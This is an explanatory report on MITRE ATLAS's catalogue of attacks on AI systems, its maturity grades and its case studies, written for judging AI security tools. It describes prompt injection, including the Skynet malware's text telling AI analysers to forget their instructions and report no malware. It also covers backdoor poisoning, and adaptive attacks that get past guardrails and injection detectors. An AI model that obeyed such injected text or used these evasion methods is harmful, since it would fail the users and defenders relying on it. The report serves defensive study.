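# MITRE ATLAS: its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, its case studies, and its use in judging AI security tools

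## What ATLAS is and how it is organised

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of ways attackers steal, mislead, corrupt or misuse AI systems. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres and works with government and industry. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), the catalogue draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points).

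ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders, and ATLAS applies the same idea to AI. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* recounts that researchers used to describe attacks on machine learning in papers, vendor blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. ATLAS gives each method a numbered entry, so a bank that catches someone copying its fraud model through repeated queries can report the number, and another bank can look it up.

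An AI security tool is a product that uses AI to defend computer systems, for example by detecting malware or sorting alerts. The term does not cover products that protect AI models. The tool is itself an AI system that attackers can target, so installing one removes some risks but adds others. Its net risk is the expected harm with the tool in place minus the expected harm without it, so a negative net risk means the tool reduces expected harm.

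Three kinds of attack matter here. Evasion means altering an input so that a model misjudges it, such as changing a malicious file so that a malware detector passes it. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside material the model has to process, such as an email. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, model weights, retrieved documents, memory or connected tools that an AI system learns from or relies on.

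### From threat matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft and MITRE released the first version of ATLAS in autumn 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* lists eleven partners, including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, the University of Toronto and the security company Deep Instinct. In spring 2021 McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several others joined for version 2.0, and the group renamed the matrix ATLAS. Christina Liaghati, then operations manager of MITRE's AI centre, told Eidson that a stronger name would help more people adopt it.

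The worries at that time were stolen models, poisoned data and adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model roughly as an optical illusion fools a person. Language models came later. In the July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the entry for prompt injection is dated October 2023, and most entries for AI agents (language models that can call tools and take actions) are dated September 2025 or later.

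The 2023 fact sheet presented ATLAS and ATT&CK as complementary, but ATT&CK has since begun to cover AI too. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The Japanese security press article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions. Defenders can therefore no longer assume that an attack on an AI system will appear only in ATLAS.

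### Tactics

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. ATLAS has 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE took from ATT&CK. In those 14, the attacker researches the target (Reconnaissance), gathers tools and accounts (Resource Development), gets in (Initial Access), runs code (Execution), keeps access through restarts and password changes (Persistence), gains higher permissions (Privilege Escalation) and avoids detection (Defense Evasion). The attacker also steals passwords (Credential Access), explores the system (Discovery), moves to other systems (Lateral Movement), gathers material (Collection), directs the machines under its control (Command and Control), takes data out (Exfiltration) and does damage (Impact). A real attack may skip some of these tactics or use them in a different order.

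MITRE has adapted the borrowed tactics to AI, and the change to Defense Evasion matters most for AI security tools. ATLAS defines this tactic as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software", so AI security tools are its target. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment; ATLAS still had the single tactic in July.

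The two tactics that ATT&CK lacks are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model. With the most access, the attacker has the model's complete internals. With less, the attacker can query the model through a programming interface or use a product that contains it. With the least, the attacker can only change the physical scene that the model's sensors record. Ordinary intrusions have no close equivalent, because legitimate use can be enough to reach a model. For example, anyone who can buy an AI malware detector can feed it files and see which ones it flags.

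AI Attack Staging is the preparation of an attack on the model, and much of it can happen on the attacker's own machines. MITRE describes one route in several linked entries:

1. The attacker queries the target model many times and records its answers.
2. Those answers serve as labels for training a proxy, a private model that imitates the target.
3. With full access to the proxy, the attacker uses an optimisation algorithm to find an altered input that the proxy misjudges.
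4. If the proxy is close enough to the target, the same input will probably fool the target as well. A few queries can confirm it.

Only the first and last steps touch the victim's system. This is why MITRE warns that some staging techniques are hard to mitigate.

### Techniques, and one record in full

A technique is a method for reaching a tactical goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower form of it. Craft Adversarial Data, for example, is numbered AML.T0043, and its five sub-techniques run from AML.T0043.000 to AML.T0043.004. One technique can serve several tactics. MITRE notes that attackers may jailbreak a language model (get it to override its safety rules) to evade its guardrails, gain privileges or set up a command channel.

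The record for Evade AI Model, the entry closest to the everyday worry about AI malware detectors, looks like this in the July 2026 file:

| Field | Content for this technique |
| --- | --- |
| Number | AML.T0015 |
| Name | Evade AI Model |
| Description | The attacker crafts data, or generates a deepfake, that stops a model from identifying its input correctly. Examples: AI-based malware detection, network scanning, biometric login |
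| References | None |
| Platforms | Predictive AI |
| ATT&CK counterpart | None |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Created | 13 May 2021 |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 |

The record also has a machine-readable identifier and an object type, which matter only to software.

Two of these fields need careful reading. The platforms field shows which systems a technique applies to, and its values are Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise (ordinary company computing). Evade AI Model is listed only under Predictive AI. That suits a classifier that scores files, but a team whose alert-sorting tool runs on a language model also has to look under prompt injection. The modification date is weak evidence that anyone has reconsidered the entry, because most of the older records have the same date, 27 May 2026, which looks like a bulk edit.

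ATLAS links both mitigations and case studies to techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure that counters the techniques it is linked to. Its record gives a category, such as policy or technical, and the phases of a system's life in which it applies. For example, Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002) means returning less information with each answer, perhaps a verdict without a confidence score, which makes it harder to train the proxy described above.

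A case study records one attack as a sequence of steps and ties each step to a technique. It is either an incident, carried out by a real adversary, or an exercise, in which researchers or a red team showed that an attack works. Since October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), technique pages have shown examples taken from those steps. Readers can therefore also look up a technique to find attacks that used it.

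### The maturity grades

With the release of September 2025, MITRE gave each technique a grade for the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized**: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

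In the July 2026 file, 45 of the 101 techniques are labelled realized, 51 demonstrated and 5 feasible. Seventeen of the 45 realized techniques have Enterprise as their only platform, and they include phishing, the use of stolen accounts and other methods that long predate current AI systems. We therefore can't conclude from this count that attackers now use almost half of all known AI attacks.

A single incident is enough for the top grade, "realized", so a technique that criminals tried once gets the same grade as one they use every day. The grades do not measure how often attackers use a technique, how often it succeeds or how much damage it does. A "realized" grade is therefore a good reason to include an attack in testing, but it does not provide a probability for a net-risk calculation.

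A reader can also go wrong by assuming that a technique's grade applies to its sub-techniques. In the July file, a technique's grade is always at least as high as those of its sub-techniques, and sometimes higher. For example, Craft Adversarial Data is graded realized, as is its sub-technique Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes an input by hand through trial and error. The other four sub-techniques, including the optimisation methods common in the academic literature, are graded only demonstrated.

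Some grades look out of date or odd, so a low grade is poor evidence that an attack has not happened. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) as feasible, although the same entry describes extensive real campaigns and cites a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This is possibly because the definition of "realized" requires an AI-enabled target, whereas these scams target people. But the parent technique, Phishing, is rated realized, so this may instead be a new entry that MITRE has not yet regraded.

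### How large the catalogue is

Secondary accounts disagree about the size of ATLAS, mostly because some count techniques and sub-techniques together. This table keeps them apart:

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | 69 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's *July 2022* (2022) release notes. The year in their heading seems wrong, because their version number precedes that of October 2021. The September 2025 row comes from MITRE, and the November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. For May 2026, the count of 101 techniques comes from *mitre atlas* (2026), a capture of MITRE's data file. The count of 57 case studies comes from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) by the training company EC-Council, which also lists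 35 mitigations and 170 techniques.

That last number is an example of the confusion. The July file has 77 sub-techniques, eight of which date from June or July, which leaves 69 for May, and 101 plus 69 is 170.

The catalogue still had 101 techniques in July, even though three were new since May, so MITRE must have merged or retired three others. Its growth therefore reflects new attacks, new submissions and editorial decisions about where one method ends and another begins, so the threefold rise in techniques since 2021 does not mean that attacks on AI have tripled.

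### Who writes the entries

Companies contributed much of the recent growth. In 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a member-supported research programme that makes its results public, started the Secure AI project to strengthen ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 contributors in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They include banks (JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Lloyds), other large users of technology such as Siemens and HCA Healthcare, and technology and security firms such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Fortinet. The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

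MITRE also works with firms individually. It developed the agent techniques of September 2025 with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

Anyone can also suggest a technique, a mitigation, a case study or a broader change through a submission process that Secure AI built. The September 2025 release included a case study from a user. Companies are often reluctant to admit that they have been attacked, and MITRE said in 2023 that it was building on its experience with protected and anonymised reporting.

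ATLAS releases used to be irregular. The release notes list three for 2024, in January, March and October. Releases are now monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter, and version numbers give the year and month, as in 2026.07. MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as a single file in its public repository, *ATLAS Data*, so a team can record which version it used and compare it with a later one. Because the catalogue changes every month, an assessment that cites ATLAS without a version is hard to check.

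Among these contributors, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft sell AI security tools in the sense defined above, and Zenity's business grows as concern about agents grows. These firms see more attacks than almost anyone else, so their submissions are valuable. But they also have a commercial interest in which threats look urgent, and little incentive to submit a case in which their own product failed. This doesn't show that any particular entry is wrong, but it does mean that the number of entries on a subject partly reflects who chose to write them.

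## How ATLAS describes prompt injection and poisoning

Prompt injection, poisoning and evasion can all cause the same visible failure, such as an AI email filter letting a malicious message through. The fix depends on which one the attacker used. For example, blocking the message does not fix a poisoned filter.

### Why a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A program built on a language model assembles one piece of text for each request. The text usually starts with the developer's instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request and the material the request concerns, such as an email or a log file. The program splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes the next token from all of them together. The model therefore receives commands and data through a single channel. Older software can keep them apart.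 A database, for instance, can receive a query through one channel and a customer's name through another, so it never runs the name as a command.

Developers put special markers between the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved document. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the weighting is a tendency learned from examples, so unusual text can overcome it. MITRE lists discovering these markers as a sub-technique (AML.T0069.000). In False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), the attacker writes part of a document so that the model mistakes it for a separate search result.

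A rule such as "never follow instructions in documents" wouldn't solve this, because users often want an assistant to follow such instructions. For example, a user might ask it to work through the steps in a support ticket that someone else wrote.

### Direct, indirect and triggered injection

MITRE divides prompt injection (AML.T0051) by how the attacker's text reaches the model:

- **Direct** (AML.T0051.000): the attacker enters the text as a user of the model.
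- **Indirect** (AML.T0051.001): the model picks up the text from another source, such as a website or database.
- **Triggered** (AML.T0051.002): a user action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection. The text may have been there for some time. This form applies only to agents.

Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which has its own entry (AML.T0054). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. MITRE's definition of direct injection also covers users who want harmful content for themselves, which would be a jailbreak under the paper's definition. Counts of "prompt injection" from different sources may therefore include different attacks.

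Indirect injection is the main concern for AI security tools because they are designed to read material from attackers. An attacker doesn't need an account on the tool, only a way to get text into the material it reads. The entry on prompt infiltration (AML.T0093) gives the examples of email, shared documents, service-desk tickets and images from which a system extracts text. Human reviewers may not see the text, since attackers can hide or encode it (AML.T0068).

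In its July 2026 file, ATLAS grades direct injection as realized and the other two forms as only demonstrated. These grades describe recorded attacks and are not a reason to test an email-reading tool for direct injection first.

The effects of an injection can last for a whole session with the model. Some systems block tool use while untrusted text is part of the current exchange. Attackers can get around this by making their instructions wait for a later exchange or a particular keyword. MITRE lists this technique as Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094).

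### What the attacker gains when the model has tools

Prompt injection can make a chatbot without tools mislead its user. The chatbot may also leak data if the user's program automatically loads images from web addresses that the model writes (AML.T0077). AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) covers attackers who use an agent's tools to query connected data sources, call other applications and, if the agent has command-line access, run arbitrary commands. Agents may also have tools that their users can't reach directly, so an attacker can gain more access than the user whose session they took over. If the agent runs on a user's own machine with broad permissions, an attacker who controls the agent can effectively control the machine (AML.T0112.000).

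ATLAS grades tool invocation as only demonstrated, but it grades both stealing data through an agent's tools (AML.T0086) and destroying data through them (AML.T0101) as realized. This may be partly because data theft doesn't require the attacker to take over the agent. A malicious tool can steal data while the agent uses it normally. A team that filtered ATLAS for realized techniques would find both kinds of damage but miss tool invocation, the step that usually leads to them.

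### Poisoning, by point of entry

ATLAS divides poisoning among several techniques, which differ in how soon the tampering takes effect and how long it lasts.

An attacker can poison training data (AML.T0020) by adding, removing or changing examples, altering their labels, or manipulating the feedback from which a system learns. The poisoning takes effect only when the owner trains or retrains the model, and the effect can remain even after the owner deletes the bad data. The result may be a general loss of accuracy or a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A malware detector with a backdoor could do well on every ordinary test and still classify any file containing the trigger as safe.

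Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A large training set therefore offers little protection by itself. In these runs the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so they don't show that 250 documents would be enough for subtler behaviour, such as ignoring one group's malware.

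**Model weights (AML.T0018.000).** The attacker changes the weights, either directly or through poisoned data and further training, so this entry overlaps with the previous one. To edit the weights directly, the attacker needs access to the model file or a victim who downloads a tampered copy. The change takes effect when the victim starts using that copy and lasts until they replace or repair it. In July 2026 MITRE added a neighbouring sub-technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), in which the attacker leaves the weights alone and alters the template that assembles the model's prompt. The template is packaged in the same file as the weights, and a defender who inspects only the weights would miss the change.

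**Retrieved documents (AML.T0070).** Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model along with the question. An attacker who can place a document in that collection can influence the answers without retraining the model. Until someone removes the document, it can affect the answer whenever the system retrieves it. It may contain an injection or false information, which is harder to filter out because it need not look like an instruction. If the attacker has hidden a forged entry inside an ordinary one, the owner can't delete the forgery directly.

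**An agent's memory or context (AML.T0080).** Some assistants store facts and preferences between sessions. In the memory form of this attack (AML.T0080.000), an injection writes to that store, so a single malicious email can affect conversations long after the original text has gone. In the thread form (AML.T0080.001), the instructions last for only one conversation, but a conversation can run over many sessions. If it takes place in a shared channel, one person's message can affect the agent's replies to everyone else.

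**Connected tools (AML.T0010.005 and AML.T0110).** The first of these numbers covers the route by which a bad tool arrives, such as a public registry, and the second covers the tampering itself. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and thousands of MCP servers are publicly available. MITRE distinguishes three places where a tool can be poisoned:

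- In its description, which the model reads when deciding what to do. A poisoned description can change how the agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. This is graded demonstrated.
- In its code. An email tool might send the message as requested and secretly copy it to the attacker. The model doesn't have to follow any malicious instruction, so defences against prompt injection don't help. This is graded realized.
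- In the results it returns while running. This is graded feasible.

A tool that was harmless when people adopted it can also turn malicious in a later update (AML.T0109, realized). Removing it from the registry doesn't remove the copies people have already installed.

MITRE separates poisoned tools from AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), in which a tool works correctly but fetches bad data. The distinction is useful after an attack because the team has to replace a poisoned tool but clean the source of poisoned data.

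### How evasion differs

Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) involves no instructions and no lasting change: the model is exactly the same after the attack as before it.

Two borderline cases could confuse a team writing up an attack. In the first, a malicious file contains text that causes a language model to call the file safe, which is evasion achieved through prompt injection. In the second, a detector misses a file because of a planted trigger. This looks like ordinary evasion, but the cause is in the training data or the weights. ATLAS covers the use of the trigger separately, as Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004).

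### NIST's draft taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own vocabulary for these attacks. In November 2026 it published a new draft by Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems. The terms may still change, as NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic and technique, while the NIST draft classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The draft's keywords include evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse. "Data poisoning" seems narrower than the range of tampering that ATLAS covers, which extends to a tool's code. A team that uses both vocabularies should record which component the attacker altered rather than rely on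 the word "poisoning".

The most useful addition in NIST's taxonomy is the attacker's knowledge. ATLAS techniques have no field for this knowledge, yet it can change test results considerably, as the experiments below show. ATLAS provides graded evidence and recorded attacks, while NIST intends its taxonomy and glossary mainly as a basis for standards and practice guides.

### Grades and mitigations

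This table gives the July 2026 grade of each main entry, with the most relevant mitigations that ATLAS links to it.

| Entry | Grade | Main linked mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection (AML.T0051) | Realized | Guardrails, guidelines, model alignment, logging, input and output validation |
| Agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated | Limited permissions, human approval, restricting tools when untrusted data is present, segmentation |
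| Training data poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized | Sanitising training data, recording where data came from, access control, model validation |
| Poisoned weights (AML.T0018.000) | Demonstrated | Code signing, access control, model validation |
| RAG poisoning (AML.T0070) | Demonstrated | Guardrails on retrieved content |
| Agent context poisoning (AML.T0080) | Demonstrated | Memory hardening |
| Poisoned tools (AML.T0010.005, AML.T0110) | Realized | On closely related entries: verifying artifacts, an AI bill of materials, scanning by registries |
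| Evasion (AML.T0015) | Realized | Model hardening, ensembles of different models, input restoration, adversarial input detection |

Guidelines are instructions to the model, such as to treat retrieved text as untrusted. Guardrails are checks outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs. Memory hardening controls who can write to an agent's memory, records where each item came from and lets the owner restore an earlier version. An AI bill of materials lists the components used to build a system.

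The links in ATLAS don't show how much a mitigation helps, and some mitigations have obvious gaps. For example, code signing can show whether anyone changed a model after its publisher signed it, but not whether the model was already compromised.

### How well the defences against injection hold up

The best evidence on this point comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but their tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, sees how the defence responds and adjusts. They automated this in three ways, and also ran a public competition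 with more than 500 participants.

The table shows the share of automated attacks that succeeded. The second column, which is not part of the study, gives the nearest ATLAS mitigation.

| Approach | Nearest ATLAS mitigation | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More careful prompts | Guidelines | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 96% to 98% against RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Model alignment | 96% against MetaSecAlign; 100% against Circuit Breakers; every case tested against StruQ |
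| Separate detectors | Guardrails | Above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Guardrails | Every case tested against Data Sentinel; 76% against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Success rates were much lower on a standard set of known attacks, at as little as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. A buyer can therefore infer very little from a low rate on a fixed list about how well a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

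The detectors failed partly because a detector that screens text for injections is a classifier, so an attacker can evade it as they would a malware detector. Many of the successful texts also looked like ordinary business messages, and a detector strict enough to catch them would have blocked many harmless ones. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

These percentages don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their attack on the detectors used the detectors' confidence scores. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. On a selected subset of tests, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.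 The models they tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and the models that helped write the attacks are no longer current.

All 12 defences try either to make the model resist an attack or to recognise one. ATLAS also lists mitigations that don't depend on either, mostly under tool invocation. If an alert-sorting agent has no permission to delete files, an injection can't make it delete them through its own tools, however persuasive the text. The study didn't test this kind of limit, so its results aren't evidence against it. Such limits do have drawbacks. MITRE notes that human approval adds work and suggests reserving the strictest forms for actions with serious consequences. Attackers can also flood the reviewers with trivial requests (AML.T0046, feasible).

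### Mathematical limits on fixed safeguards

Better guardrails may lower those success rates, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any fixed set of guardrails can reduce them to zero. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof extends the reasoning of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

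Vassilev (2025), a NIST researcher, had already published an argument of this kind in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. He starts from a version of Gödel's theorem in which, for every checker, there is some truth it can't establish. He applies this to guardrails that enforce a policy on what an AI system may do, and concludes that no set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

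*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (November 2026) reaches a related result for agents with a different argument. It models a guardrail as a program that decides whether another program may run. The guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program, and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. No guardrail can be both, because it would have to sort all programs correctly into dangerous and harmless, and no algorithm can do that when "dangerous" depends on what a program does. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

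This result still allows a guardrail that is sound but not complete, meaning that it blocks every attack but also some harmless actions. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound, though useless. In practice, a defender has to choose between missing some attacks and blocking some harmless actions, and using strict permissions is a deliberate choice to block some harmless actions. The proofs also don't establish how often a guardrail will fail or how hard the failures are to find. A guardrail that fails on one input in ten and one that fails on one in a billion both count as imperfect, and a defender needs tests with adaptive attackers to tell them apart.

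## The case studies, and attacks on security products among them

MITRE's July 2026 file has 68 case studies, numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067. Each record gives a summary, the target, the actor (whoever carried out the attack), a date and a label, either "incident" or "exercise". Incidents also have a reporter (whoever made the attack public). Most records link to outside sources, such as a company's blog post or a research paper.

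For each step of the attack, MITRE gives the technique, the tactic it served, a short account of what the attacker did and the number of the next step. MITRE doesn't always assign tactics consistently. For example, researchers got malicious material past both Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, but MITRE filed the final step under Defense Evasion for Cylance and under Impact for Proofpoint. A defender who searched only Defense Evasion would miss the Proofpoint case.

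Some steps in the case studies describe things that never happened. In July 2025, someone slipped code into an extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The code told an AI agent to delete the user's files. In the last step of the case study (AML.CS0047), the agent deletes them, but according to the study's summary, Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

The labels are also a little imprecise. AML.CS0006 is labelled an incident but looks more like an exercise, since it describes outside researchers finding a badly configured server at the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Five records have no outside sources, so readers can't check them.

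### What the 68 cases cover

Of the 68 cases, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. Five of the exercises and three of the incidents target a security product. This count treats VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, as a security product because security companies use those files to train detectors. It leaves out five cases in which someone fooled an identity check such as face recognition.

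Attacks on security products used to make up a much larger share of the collection. ATLAS had 15 cases in October 2021, according to MITRE's release notes, and six of them were attacks on security products. Only two of the 53 cases added since then were. Most of the newer cases concern chatbots, coding assistants and other agents. Researchers may just have moved on to newer targets, so the change doesn't show that security products have become safer.

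The earliest attack among the ATLAS case studies is the poisoning of Tay (AML.CS0009), a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay used its conversations as training data, so anyone could add to that data by tweeting at it, without breaking into any system. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to send it racist and abusive messages, using a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. Tay then began to produce similar language in conversations with other people, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its launch.

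In the Azure exercise (AML.CS0010), Microsoft's AI red team tried to disrupt one of the company's internal cloud services. The team entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and training data, and copied them. It then used the stolen model to prepare inputs the model would misjudge, tested them through an exposed programming interface, and used them against the live service. Much of this was ordinary intrusion, and tighter control of accounts and files might have stopped the team before it reached the steps specific to AI. MITRE doesn't name the service or describe the disruption.

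### Attacks on detection models, 2019 to 2022

This table lists the eight cases against security products by date.

| Case | Year and type | Attacker | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AML.CS0003 | 2019, exercise | Skylight Cyber | Cylance's malware detector | Worked |
| AML.CS0008 | 2019, exercise | Silent Break Security | Proofpoint's email filter | Worked |
| AML.CS0000 | 2020, exercise | Palo Alto Networks | Its own detector of malware traffic | Worked, perhaps only on a stand-in |
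| AML.CS0001 | 2020, exercise | Palo Alto Networks | Its own detector of botnet domain names | Worked, perhaps only on a stand-in |
| AML.CS0002 | 2020, incident | Unknown | VirusTotal | Corrupted shared data; no later harm recorded |
| AML.CS0014 | 2021, exercise | Kaspersky | Its own malware detector | Worked for most files |
| AML.CS0032 | 2022, incident | Unknown | A commercial detector of phishing sites | Fooled one component; others caught the sites |
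| AML.CS0043 | 2025, incident | Unknown | AI tools that analyse malware | Failed on both models tested |

Skylight's researchers read Cylance's public talks and patents, then switched on detailed logging in its malware detector, which showed how it scored each file. They found that a second model could override the main one if the second classified a file as good. So they took features of known good files and added them to malware. This gave them a single string they could append to a malicious file to get it past the detector. MITRE gives no success rate.

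Researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in email headers, the technical information that most readers never see. They sent many emails through the filter and used the scores to train a copy of its model. From the copy, they learned that "calculation" and "asset" made an email look safer, while "software" and "unsub" made it look worse. They then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through. This is the proxy method described earlier, and the product made it easier by giving out scores that its users didn't need.

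**Kaspersky.** This exercise tested whether keeping a malware detection model out of attackers' reach helps protect it. Kaspersky's detector extracts features of each file on the customer's machine and sends them to a model on the company's servers. Kaspersky's researchers worked without access to that model. They took the extractor apart to learn which features it collected, scanned a set of files to get the model's verdicts, and trained a proxy model on the features and verdicts. An algorithm then altered malware to evade the proxy while keeping the harmful part intact, and most of the altered files also evaded the real detector. As employees, the researchers may have had some advantage over outsiders, but a customer with enough skill could take every step they took.

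In one exercise, a team at Palo Alto Networks trained a model to resemble the company's production detector of malware traffic. When the team removed a few fields from the traffic's headers, the model judged the traffic harmless with more than 80% confidence. The other exercise concerned the domain names that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) generate automatically. A public model detected more than 70% of these names for 16 botnet families. When the team inserted one string into each name, detection fell below 25% for all 16. MITRE lists the company's own products as the targets, but these figures seem to come from the substitute models.

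**VirusTotal.** McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had turned one sample into many variants with a program that rewrites code, and had uploaded them to VirusTotal in a short time. Most of the variants wouldn't run, yet several security companies began to classify them as that ransomware. The attacker therefore corrupted the data that detectors learn from. But MITRE doesn't report that any detector missed real ransomware or blocked harmless files as a result, and the motive is unknown. This is one of the five records without outside sources.

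**The phishing detector.** Norton's researchers found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial product that detects fake login pages. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name (25 examples), blurred the logo (23) or cropped it (20), among other simple edits. These changes fooled the model that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the product flagged the sites. In the Cylance case, by contrast, fooling the second model was enough because it could override the first. Whether an extra model makes a product safer therefore depends on how the product combines the models' outputs.

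### Skynet

AML.CS0043 is the only case in ATLAS of prompt injection against a security product. The primary account is Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a piece of malware to VirusTotal that its author had apparently named Skynet. The code contained a passage telling any AI tool that might analyse it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and answer that it had found no malware.

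MITRE breaks the attack into eight steps. The right-hand column gives the result of each.

| Step | What the attacker or malware does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The attacker writes the injection (AML.T0065) | Done, though crudely |
| 2 | The attacker puts it in the malware (AML.T0017) | Done |
| 3 | An AI analysis tool reads it (AML.T0051.000) | Happened in Check Point's tests |
| 4 | The tool fails to report the malware (AML.T0015) | Didn't happen with either model |
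| 5 | The malware checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment (AML.T0097) | The code contains several such checks |
| 6 | It looks for a private key used to log in to other machines (AML.T0055) | It only prints the key on the screen |
| 7 | It collects two files about the victim's network connections (AML.T0037) | It only prints them on the screen |
| 8 | It opens a connection through Tor, an anonymity network, to send out the data (AML.T0025) | It sets up the connection but sends nothing |

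Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, after making sure they had no access they could use to cause damage. Both continued their analysis and didn't follow the injected instructions. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the model correctly flagged the file as malicious.

This is weak evidence about AI analysis tools in general. The test covered one clumsy text and two models, both now old and from the same company. Check Point Research thought the attempt was probably far from working, and the malware looks like an unfinished prototype.

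MITRE's classification of the case is also odd. It lists the Skynet text as direct prompt injection, although the text reaches the model inside a file that someone asked it to analyse, which fits MITRE's own definition of indirect injection. Skynet is one of the incidents that could justify the "realized" grade for direct injection, while indirect injection is still graded only as "demonstrated". A team that relied on these grades might conclude that no real attacker had tried indirect injection, although Skynet was such an attempt. It might also assume that a realized technique has worked, but Skynet's injection failed.

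### macOS.Gaslight

A year later, a more elaborate attempt turned up in malware for Apple computers. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that gives its operator remote control of a machine and can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the user's stored passwords. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, has high confidence that the program belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. One reason is that Apple's built-in malware protection matches the program to a family that SentinelLABS had already linked to that country.

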